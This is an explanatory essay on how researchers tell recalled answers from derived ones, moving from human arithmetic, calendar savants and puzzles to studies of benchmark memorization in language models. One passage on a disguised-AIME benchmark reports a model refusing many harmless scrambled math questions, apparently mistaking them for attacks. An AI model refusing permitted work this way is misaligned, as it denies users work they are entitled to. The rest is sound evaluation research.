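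Barrouillet, Thevenot and a colleague tested 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. They expected fast counting to work only for numbers up to 4, because people can attend to only about four items at once. Among the 51 adults who reported remembering nearly all the small sums, each extra unit added 46 milliseconds to the response time when both numbers were 4 or less. Response times did not increase in this way for sums from 7 to 10 that included a number above 4, excluding ties and sums with 1.

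Critics replied that 1 + 4 was 48 milliseconds faster than 2 + 3 in these data, although both require counting to 5. They also found no break at 4 after excluding the unusually fast sums that come to 9 or 10. Thevenot and Barrouillet, in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (2020), objected to excluding those sums, arguing that if interference between memories caused the slowdown, it should affect the other small sums too.

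The dispute continues. Andras and Macizo, in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* (2026), tested 61 first- and sixth-graders. When the two numbers being added were different, both groups took longer over larger sums. The counting theory requires very small sums to be treated separately, but the sixth-graders' times did not show this. However, *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) reports that a parietal brain region responds more strongly to the size of very small sums as children get older. One might expect the opposite if children had simply replaced counting with memory, though this region also responds to the size of numbers in other tasks.

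The lack of transfer seems the best evidence so far because it helps distinguish between the two explanations. It favours memory, at least for the students tested. Even if the counting theory is right, adults don't work out 3 + 2 from first principles. They would be using a stored procedure instead of a stored answer.

### Asking people how they did it

A simpler approach is to ask people how they got each answer. When LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) did this with 16 adults, the participants reported remembering the answers to over 80% of the smaller sums but only about 47% of those above 10, leaving out ties such as 4 + 4. They said they had worked out the rest by counting or by breaking the sum into easier parts.

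Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) gave groups different instructions before similar problems, some suggesting that people usually remember the answers and others that people often work them out. People's reports of how they solved the problems shifted in the suggested direction, and the instructions also affected response times. The instructions may therefore have changed how people solved the problems as well as what they reported.

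According to Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol, in *Retrieval or nonretrieval strategies in mental arithmetic?* (2007), Kirk and Ashcraft also worried that people may be unable to observe a process as quick as remembering a sum, and that having to report on it may change what they do. There is some evidence that reporting has this effect. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003) found that people who were less fluent at arithmetic became slower and more accurate when they had to describe their methods.

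In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon defend verbal reports in general, provided that researchers explain how people produce them. In their model, people who think aloud describe what they are attending to in short-term memory. Someone adding 37 and 28 can report getting 50, then 15, then 65. Someone who remembers the answer to 3 + 2 has no intermediate result to report, and someone who counts to it in a tenth of a second may not notice one. Both will probably say that they just knew.

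Thevenot and her colleagues therefore tried to detect calculation without asking about it, using the fact that breaking a number into parts makes the number itself harder to remember. They showed 57 students two numbers and then a third. Sometimes the students had to say whether the third was the sum of the first two, and sometimes whether it lay between them. On some trials they then saw a fourth number and had to say whether it was one of the first two.

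Students recognized 96% of the original numbers after comparing, but only 87% after adding. The difference was clear for two-digit numbers and for single digits with sums above 10, but not significant for smaller sums, which suggests that the students remembered those answers. In a second experiment, people who were good at arithmetic also seemed to remember the answers for single digits with sums above 10.

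The method still can't exclude very fast counting, which might finish before memory of the original numbers begins to fade. *Switch costs and the operand-recognition paradigm* (2010) raises another difficulty, that some of the delay may come from switching between tasks. Going from a hard addition to a recognition question may take time even if the person remembers the numbers perfectly.

### The weekday of any date

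Some people can name the weekday of almost any date within seconds. Many are autistic savants, who combine an exceptional ability with difficulties in other areas. They often can't explain how they do it, as Jarrett notes in *Calendar calculating savants with autism* (2009). One savant, FC, explains his method in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* by pointing to a piano and saying that C is Monday, D is Tuesday and so on. This explains how he labels the days but not how he gets from a date to a day. He was right about 18 of 20 dates, half of them in future years.

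People could do more of this from memory than one might expect. A year has only 14 possible calendars, because 1 January can fall on any of seven weekdays and the year may or may not be a leap year. The calendars follow a 28-year cycle, which most century years interrupt. The whole pattern repeats every 400 years, which is exactly 20,871 weeks.

These cycles make answers about even very remote dates hard to interpret. Tes, a magazine for teachers, describes tests by the psychologist Richard Cowan with dates up to the year 820,000. Nobody has memorized a calendar for that year, but it is the same as the calendar for 2000, because the two years are exactly 2,045 cycles of 400 years apart. Someone who knows the cycle can do a little arithmetic and then recall the calendar for 2000. Cowan had also followed two boys, aged five and six, who learned calendars on purpose but answered questions about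 dates using regularities they had noticed.

Wrong answers provide another clue. Mottron, Lemmens, Gagnon and Seron (2006) tested a savant known as DBC on every date in a year. His errors were scattered at random, and he made different ones when retested a year later. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, he could also answer reversed questions that an ordinary calendar formula cannot solve. The researchers concluded that he retrieved the information from memory in some flexible way.

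Their evidence counts against a faulty formula, which should go wrong on the same dates each time, but a date memorised wrongly should stay wrong too. Reversed questions, such as which years have 1 March on a Wednesday, also don't always require memory. That date falls on a Wednesday in 2000, 2006, 2017, 2023 and 2028. The gaps are 6, 11, 6 and 5 years, and they repeat in that order until the end of the century, so someone who knew them could produce a long list from a single year.

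Many calendrical savants take longer to answer questions about more remote years, which may be because they calculate or because they have practised nearby years more. Cowan and Frith (2009), in *Do Calendrical Savants Use Calculation to Answer Date Questions?*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to test these explanations. They could scan only two savants, and head movements spoiled one man's data for ordinary arithmetic. Parietal areas became more active during both mental arithmetic and date questions, and their activity increased for more remote dates. Cowan and Frith concluded that the savants were calculating and had become fast through intensive practice.

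This is reasonable support for calculation, but it comes from only two people, and overlapping brain activity does not show that the same steps took place. A scan of another savant showed activity in areas people typically use to remember. Different savants may well use different methods, and the same person may use memory for dates in this year and arithmetic for dates in 1750.

Calendar calculation can be taught, at least in part. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, researchers taught it to autistic people with and without savant skills and to a comparison group. Even the comparison group reached about 75% accuracy after 35 minutes of training.

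### A bat and a ball

In 2005, the psychologist Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three questions meant to measure whether people check an answer that comes easily to mind. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10. The test soon became so popular that researchers worried people were remembering the answers.

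In *The Non-Effects of Repeated Exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) studied 14,053 people who took online surveys for pay, some of whom had seen the test as many as 25 times. On average, each further attempt raised their score by only 0.024 questions out of three, which would add up to little more than half a question over 24 more attempts. The gain came entirely from a minority who kept spending time on the questions.

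Earlier studies had found that people who said they knew the test did better on it. Bialek and Pennycook (2018), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test Is Robust to Multiple Exposures*, found the same in six studies with about 2,500 people. But the scores still predicted other traits, such as numeracy and susceptibility to common errors of judgement, about as well as before. Findings on exposure probably differ partly because people who think carefully about a puzzle are more likely to remember seeing it. Their higher scores may then come from how carefully they think, not from having seen the puzzle.

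The people in these surveys had seen the questions before, but probably nobody had told them the answers. Someone who thought of 10 cents the first time would have only a wrong answer to remember. So a test can be almost as useful after people have seen its questions as it was before. A leaked exam question that comes with its solution is different because it gives people the right answer to remember.

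Even people new to the puzzle sometimes solve it quickly. In *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bago and De Neys report seven studies in which people answered versions of the problem twice. They first answered under a short deadline while holding a pattern in memory, which left them little chance to deliberate. They then answered again with no time limit. Many of those who were right at the end had been right the first time.

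Bago and De Neys changed the objects and amounts and excluded people who already knew the original solution, so these quick answers were unlikely to be memories of "5 cents". But the participants had years of experience with prices and differences, and some may have had a practised method for such problems. A fast correct answer shows that someone did not need a long calculation at that moment, but not whether they recalled the answer, used a method they already knew, or saw the relation between the two prices for the first time.

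### When a memory feels like a new idea

Research on cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a remembered idea for a new one of their own, suggests that even the people answering in these experiments sometimes don't know whether they remembered something.

Brown and Murphy (1989), in *Cryptomnesia: Delineating Inadvertent Plagiarism*, had people in groups of four take turns naming members of a category. Each person then tried to recall their own items, and afterwards to think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. Although they were told to avoid other people's items, about 3% to 9% of their answers repeated what someone else had said. They most often copied the person who had spoken just before them.

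These were simple lists, and the error might be more or less common with mathematical ideas or scientific hypotheses. But people made it within a single session, when everyone had a reason to keep track of who had said what. Someone who read a proof twenty years ago is much less likely to notice that they are remembering its main step. They may work out the remaining details themselves and sincerely remember finding the whole proof.

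In 1976 a New York court had to decide a similar question about a song. The publisher of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, had sued George Harrison over "My Sweet Lord". Harrison and others described in court how he had developed the song. The judge found that Harrison had copied the earlier one without being aware of it.

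## Experiments that alter a known question

People can mistake a memory for a new idea, so their accounts of how they found an answer may be unreliable. Instead of relying on such accounts, an examiner who suspects that a person or a model has seen a question before can change the question and check whether the answer changes as it should.

### Two kinds of change

Researchers call a deliberate change to a known question a perturbation. Some perturbations alter only the wording. "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?" might become "What do you get if you add up the first hundred whole numbers?", and the answer is still 5050. Others alter a detail that affects the answer. If the last number is 101 instead of 100, the answer becomes 5151.

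| | New wording, same answer | Small edit, new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall predicts | The right answer if the memory survives the rewording, otherwise a mistake | The old answer, which is now wrong |
| Derivation predicts | The right answer | The new answer |

Changing a number in a known question is usually a better test than rewording it. If the question asks for the sum of the integers from 1 to 100, recall and derivation both give 5050 however it is worded, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Rewording can expose only a memory that depends on particular words. It is still a useful control, because a model that fails on a harmless rewording may also fail on an edited question for reasons unrelated to the new number.

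Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of change in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They had noticed that models often give the right answer before writing any working, and wanted to know whether the models had silently calculated it or memorized it. They tested three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, on 250 grade-school word problems in 11 languages. For each model, they picked the problems it solved without written working at least once in ten attempts. They then either changed one number or paraphrased and reordered the text while keeping every number.

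After the number was changed, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems when it wrote no steps, and to 20% when it could write them out. After the paraphrase, it solved 81% without written steps and 99% with them. The models tended to repeat the old answer more often in languages with less training text. In Swahili, the smallest model repeated it for 52% of the problems when it wrote no steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized some of the problems but mostly recomputed the answers.

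The conclusion seems right, though the percentages are only a rough guide. According to a check by another model, about 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before, so some of the "old" answers were correct. The percentages also measure how often a model repeated the old answer, not how often it found the new one, so any other wrong answer looks like a success. And because the problems were chosen from those a model had solved at least once in ten attempts, some of those successes were probably lucky, and the model would have failed a few of these problems on a second try even if the wording had not changed.

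### New rules and new numbers

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023), an influential early experiment of this kind, kept familiar tasks but changed an assumption behind them. For example, 27 + 62 = 89 in base 10. In base 9, the same digits stand for 25 and 56, and their sum, 81, is written as 100. The method is the same except that one carries at nine instead of ten.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 familiar tasks with altered rules. In one, a version of the programming language Python counted the positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. In another, knights and bishops swapped places at the start of a chess game. A third required addition in bases other than 10, such as base 9. The models generally did better than chance under the new rules but much worse than under the usual ones. Simple check questions tested whether a model had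 understood the new rule. The results suggest that the models relied heavily on procedures fitted to the usual rules, though most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, kept the rules but changed the details of questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to come out even. They generated 50 variants from each template and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

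Most models did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9b-it, a small model from Google, fell from 87% to 79.1%. Stronger models changed less. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%, and its o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that models cannot reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

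Another set of questions adds a remark that has no bearing on the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell from 92.7% on the ordinary variants to 77.4% on these questions for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18% for Phi-3-mini.

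A model that subtracts the small kiwis can't be recalling the answer, because the numbers are new. It may be recalling a procedure, having learned that nearly every number in a school problem has to go into the calculation. Pupils who have done a lot of word problems might make the same mistake.

### Do the GSM-Symbolic results hold up?

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the 25 models. All 20 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nineteen scored lower on the variants than on the original questions, and the average drop over all 20 was about 5 points. But most of the individual drops were small enough to be due to chance.

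The 5,000 variants are less evidence than they seem, because they come from only 100 templates. A model that finds one template hard will probably fail most of its 50 variants. To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues fitted the following equation to each model's answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u represents how easy each template is for the model. The main quantity of interest is b, the effect of altering the question. They estimated b 2,000 times, each time with a different random selection of templates, to see how much the estimate depended on the selection.

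Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, meaning one that would arise less than 5% of the time if altering the questions made no difference. All eight were drops. But with 20 models tested, some could pass that threshold by chance. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60% to 39.7%, remained significant.

They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original questions. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question, so a question containing 10 and 1,000 would score 1 + 3 = 4. With the original prompt, four of the eight models made more mistakes on questions with larger numbers. After they accounted for the size of the numbers, the effect of altering the question was no longer significant for four models.

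| Model | Original questions (%) | Variants (%) | Significant after allowing for number size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | No |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | No |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | Yes |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | No |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82.0 | 75.1 | Yes |

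Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that their variants had more three-digit answers but thought the models could handle them. When they checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out, 98.9% were correct for GSM8K and 98.3% for the variants. This small difference adds up because a question often needs several calculations. If a question needs four, and the errors are independent, the model will get all of them right 95.7% of the time on the original questions and 93.4% of the time on the variants. This gap of 2.3 points is a large part of the 3.4 points that the model lost in the repeat experiment.

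Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four other prompts. Each included eight worked examples, as the original had, but presented them differently. One reworded the solutions, and another set out what was given and what the model had to find. The other two asked for a short Python program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. In five of the models, the drop was not significant with any of the four prompts.

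The other three models each behaved differently. The drop in phi-2 persisted with both prompts in ordinary language and disappeared with both program prompts, which suggests that the model had trouble with arithmetic. In gemma-2b, the drop persisted when the solutions were only reworded but disappeared when the model had to list the given quantities first, so it may have lost track of which number belonged to what. In Phi-3.5-mini, the drop was barely significant with one of the program prompts.

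A gap can also close because a model gets worse at the original questions. With the reworded solutions, Phi-3.5-mini fell from 87% to 73% on the originals and from 79.4% to 72.8% on the variants. This could mean that the usual prompt had been helping it recall the originals, or that it handled the new format poorly. The format clearly affected Llama-3-8B, which fell from 55% to 21% on the originals with the reworded solutions and often gave no answer. Długosz and colleagues suspect learned patterns in only two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, and say confirming any of these explanations would require looking inside the models.

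Their study is a good reason not to draw conclusions about reasoning from a drop of a few points in one model. But a drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one reliably. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse, which would be unlikely by luck alone if their results were independent. But every model answered the same questions, so if the originals were slightly easier, all the models would tend to do better on them. The typical drop is probably real, but we don't know how much of it is due to memory.

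### The original authors' reply

Other researchers had raised similar statistical objections, and Mirzadeh and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. They compared the scores on 50 sets of variants with the score on the original questions, which they treated as exact, and found significant differences for most models. They accept that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they do not think extensive testing adds much to their main point.

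They disagree with their critics about what reasoning should look like. They imagine a pupil who can do all ten primary-school questions in a test and none of the ten secondary-school ones. The pupil scores 50%, but treating each answer as a coin toss would be misleading. Similarly, they argue, a model that truly understands a question should get it right whatever names appear in it, and a model that doesn't should always get it wrong. Gemma2-9b did neither, since it solved some questions with certain names and failed the same questions with others. They admit that they should have stated these assumptions more clearly.

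An average score would hide this inconsistency, which shows that the model is unreliable but not that it recalls answers. Someone who derives every answer but is sometimes careless would also be inconsistent. The original score is also inexact. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points if we treat those questions as a sample of the ones that could have been asked, and many of the drops are not much larger than that.

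The repeat experiment also gave some very different scores. Gemma-7b had the largest drop in the original results, from 50% to 25.6%, whereas Długosz and colleagues found a drop from 48% to 47.7%. They think most such differences arose because the developers had updated the models. Gemma-7b's may have a simpler cause, because the original paper also lists 25.6% on the variants for Gemma-7b-it, a version with different training, and one of the two figures may be a copying error.

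### When the remembered method stops working

All 50 variants of a GSM-Symbolic question need the same steps, so a model that has stored a template for the question can solve them all. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for edits that would make such a template fail. They chose 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for American high-school students, and had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each, one with a simple edit and one with a hard edit. Both versions stayed close to the original wording but had a new answer. The original method still worked after the simple edit but not after the hard one.

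In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are picked at random to give a talk, and the solver must find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and the first must be sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with the first on one side and the third on the other, so 20 orders work and the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

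The simple edits made little difference to most of the 18 models, while the hard ones lowered every model's score. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the original problems, 95% of the simple edits and 78% of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 67%, 62% and 39%. These drops alone are weak evidence about memory, because the hard edits also make the problems harder. Someone who had never seen the originals would probably also do worse on the hard versions.

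Huang and colleagues therefore read through the wrong answers. In samples of 20 errors, they judged that about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from applying a remembered method or assuming that an original condition still held. The samples are small and the judgements partly subjective. Repeating the old answer accounted for less than 10% of the errors on the hard edits in 15 of the 18 models, so checking only for old answers would have missed most of the influence of memory.

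A model can also make such mistakes when it can solve the new problem. One of the original problems asked for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation. Its hard version changed the equation and asked for only the smallest. In 20 attempts, o1-mini got this right 15 times. The other five times, it solved the new equation but gave all the solutions, as the original problem had required. Someone who saw only one of those five answers would be wrong to conclude that the model could not reason about the problem.

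Some of the strongest evidence of recall in this study comes from a weaker model, MetaMath-13B. MATH has a training portion, which developers are free to use, and a test portion, which they are supposed to leave out. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original problems from the training portion but only 7% of their simple edits. On the test portion, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the edits. Its score should have fallen there too if the edits had made the problems harder, so recall is the best explanation. The test portion serves as a very useful control, which most studies of altered questions lack.

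Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, so they could be certain that the models had seen it. This helped nearly all the models with the simple edits. With the hard edits, it helped the models solve some problems they had failed before, but misled them on others they had solved. For most models the net gain was less than 5 points. Seeing a similar problem can therefore help or harm, depending on whether its method still applies.

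### Memorizing and learning together

A model that fails an altered version of a question it has memorized may still have learned something more general. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie et al., 2024) shows this using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Bob would be a knight. His statement would then be true, which would make Ann a knight, a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Now suppose Bob instead says "One of us is a knight and the other is a knave." If Ann were a knight, her statement would be true, so Bob would be a knave. But his statement would then be true, which is impossible for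 a knave. So Ann is a knave and Bob is a knight. Changing one sentence reverses the answer, although the two puzzles look almost the same and need the same kind of reasoning.

Xie and colleagues trained models on such puzzles and then tested them on slightly altered versions. They measured memorization by multiplying the share of puzzles a model solved by the share of those it failed after the change. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles and then fails 60% of those after the change scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A model scores low if it solves few puzzles or if it still solves them after the change.

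After training, the models solved nearly all the puzzles they had trained on but failed many of the altered ones, so they had memorized a lot. They also got better at puzzles they had never seen, including ones with a different number of people. They had apparently learned something about solving these puzzles while memorizing particular ones. A high memorization score shows that a model often relies on memory for familiar puzzles, but we can't infer from it how the model would do on an unfamiliar one.

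### Newer models

Later models lose much less accuracy when someone changes the names and numbers in school problems. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions from GSM-Symbolic. The model scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants, a drop of 1.3 points. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the variant in 5. Writing programs instead of reasoning in words did not make it more robust.

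The 1,000 pairs again come from only 100 templates, one of which appears 11 times, so a few awkward templates could account for most of the 18 failures. The small drop also does not show that the model derives its answers. It may have a good solution template for each type of question, and the GSM-Symbolic variants have been public since 2024, so a newer model could have trained on them.

For their *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised harder problems without changing their content. They altered the text of questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text along a winding path through a grid. Someone who knew the rule for the change could recover the original with pen and paper in every case. They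 also gave the models the rule, except when the only change was inserting "not not" before some of the words.

Most of the strongest models lost little accuracy on the disguised questions. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to answer many of the questions. Its safety training may have led it to treat scrambled text as an attempted attack. Among the open-weight models, accuracy fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

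The experiment can't show that the open-weight models had memorized the problems and the strongest ones had not. A model may fail because it can't unscramble the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text wound back and forth along the rows of the grid and 65% when it wound up and down the columns, although the mathematics was the same. A model that succeeds may have unscrambled the problem and then recalled the answer.

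In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues left the problems unchanged but had models solve several in a row. The open-weight models became less accurate on the last problem. Their accuracy therefore depended partly on what came before the question, which is another reason to compare altered questions with originals under otherwise identical conditions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to computer code in *RepoReasoner*. They asked seven models to predict the results of software tests from real projects, then rewrote the tests' inputs and outputs while keeping the logic. All seven did worse on the rewritten tests, and Wang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to memorization. That is plausible because the projects were public, but unfamiliar values may also be harder to follow through a program.

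### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) altered riddles so that the usual approach gives the wrong answer. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation because Monday is three days after Friday.

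In one study, researchers collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. They gave both versions ten times each to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the literal versions. In 90.8% of their mistakes on the literal versions, they found a trick where none was needed.

This is better evidence of memory than a simple drop in accuracy, because removing the trick should make a question easier, if anything. Fascendini and colleagues also checked which riddles the models could continue word for word from the opening lines. When a model could continue a riddle, it was more likely to solve that riddle but less likely to solve its look-alike. We would not expect this pattern if some riddles were just harder than others.

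The models still changed their approach somewhat, looking for a trick in 82.7% of the genuine riddles and 49.7% of the look-alikes. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized when there was none. All nine models answered without extended reasoning and had to give one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. With more time to work through the question, they might have noticed that the cowboy had stayed until Monday. Expecting a trick is sensible when someone asks "How is that possible?", since people rarely ask this about ordinary events, but it was a mistake to keep looking for one after the details had ruled it out.

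### Do people make the same mistakes?

Fascendini and colleagues gave the same questions to 100 adults, who each answered three riddles and three look-alikes. The adults solved 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes, whereas the models did better on the riddles. People more often made mistakes by taking a riddle literally than by finding a trick in a plain question.

The comparison favors the people, because the models had probably seen most of the riddles, whereas the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle in question. The remaining people had no remembered answer to mislead them. Researchers would have to give the look-alikes to people who know the originals well to find out whether familiar answers draw them in the same way.

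Older research suggests that people often fail to solve an altered problem when they have just practised a method that doesn't work on it. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first once and the third twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems with the same solution, people got jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The practised method leaves 42 units, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units leaves 25. Many of those who had practised failed to find this solution, while most people who had not practised solved the problem easily.

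## Experiments with questions nobody has seen

An altered question still resembles the original, so remembering the original can help or mislead the person or model answering it. An examiner can avoid this by asking a held-out question, one they cannot have seen before.

Researchers have three main ways to get questions a model hasn't seen. They can write new questions of a familiar kind, which rules out a stored answer but not a stored method. They can use questions from after the model's training cutoff, which works as long as that date is reliable. Or they can teach the model separate facts while keeping a particular connection between them out of the training data.

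### New school problems

GSM1k is the best-known set of new questions of a familiar kind, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created it for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, to find out how much of models' scores on GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, came from leaked questions. They had people write 1,205 new questions without help from any language model. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so he has to sell them at 40 + 24/6 = $44 each.

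A lower score on new questions is difficult to interpret if those questions are also harder, which was one of the problems with GSM-Symbolic. Zhang and colleagues therefore worked to match the difficulty of GSM8K. They showed each writer three GSM8K questions and asked for a new one with a given number of steps. A second person solved the new question without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. They also removed questions until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 first drafts.

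They then checked whether the new questions matched the old ones. People who saw four old questions and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people, given 15 minutes to solve as many questions as they could, solved an average of 4.07 old ones and 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained on text from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

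The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new questions. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, lost little or nothing. Chance is unlikely to explain an 8-point gap, because a model that could solve 80% of the questions in two sets of about 1,200 would get scores more than about 3 points apart only one time in twenty.

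The strongest models may have done well because they could solve the problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K, or because their developers had removed leaked questions more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean only its largest model's training data. They also point out that Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new questions, which it could not have done by remembering answers.

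So remembered answers probably added only a few points to most models' scores. But every GSM1k question was meant to look like a GSM8K question, so the experiment can't show whether a model works out each problem or applies a good set of templates for school arithmetic.

### Unpublished research problems

Templates should help less with problems from mathematical research. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians started First Proof, a project to test models on such problems. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain that AI systems search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they have solved a problem or found its solution there. The mathematicians therefore chose ten questions from their own work whose answers they had found but not made public. They posted the questions with encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to answer them.

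Even so, some of the answers were less private than the team had thought. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the models the team tried gave confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof for the ninth turned out to exist already. Martin Hairer, who wrote the first problem, had once had a sketch of its proof on his website, and an archive had kept a copy. The models still failed to fill in the gaps, so a partial answer online does not guarantee success.

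According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, models used by companies and the public together solved at least six of the ten problems. But it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work came from the models rather than the people guiding them.

For the second batch, the organizers ran the tests themselves. They asked mathematicians for problems that needed an unusual idea and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Contributors had to describe in advance what was new about the proof and how hard the problem was. They also agreed not to discuss it with an AI system unless the provider kept no record of the conversation (zero data retention), because a question typed into a chatbot might end up in the training data of a later model. When the organizers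 tried out the first batch, they turned off data sharing, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

In April, the contributors gave the candidate problems to versions of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 under zero data retention, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organizers dropped two problems as a result. One model immediately reduced the first to a published result, and a model working on the second found a paper that quickly led to the answer. None of the models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

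This is a sensible way to look for near neighbours, because a model that knows the literature well may find one that the contributor has never heard of. But it can also miss one that a stronger model with more time may find later.

The organizers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times and check their work. The harnesses were the UCLA Moonshot Harness, Princeton's Momus, and ProofCouncil, by a team mainly from ETH Zurich. Each of the four systems got one attempt at the ten problems, with 24 hours and no human help. Errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions.

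Thirty mathematicians then graded the solutions, two or three to each. The organizers used names such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot to hide which system had written each solution. The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. The first two grades counted as a pass. They were told to grade a correct and comprehensible proof no lower than minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems that were not in the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

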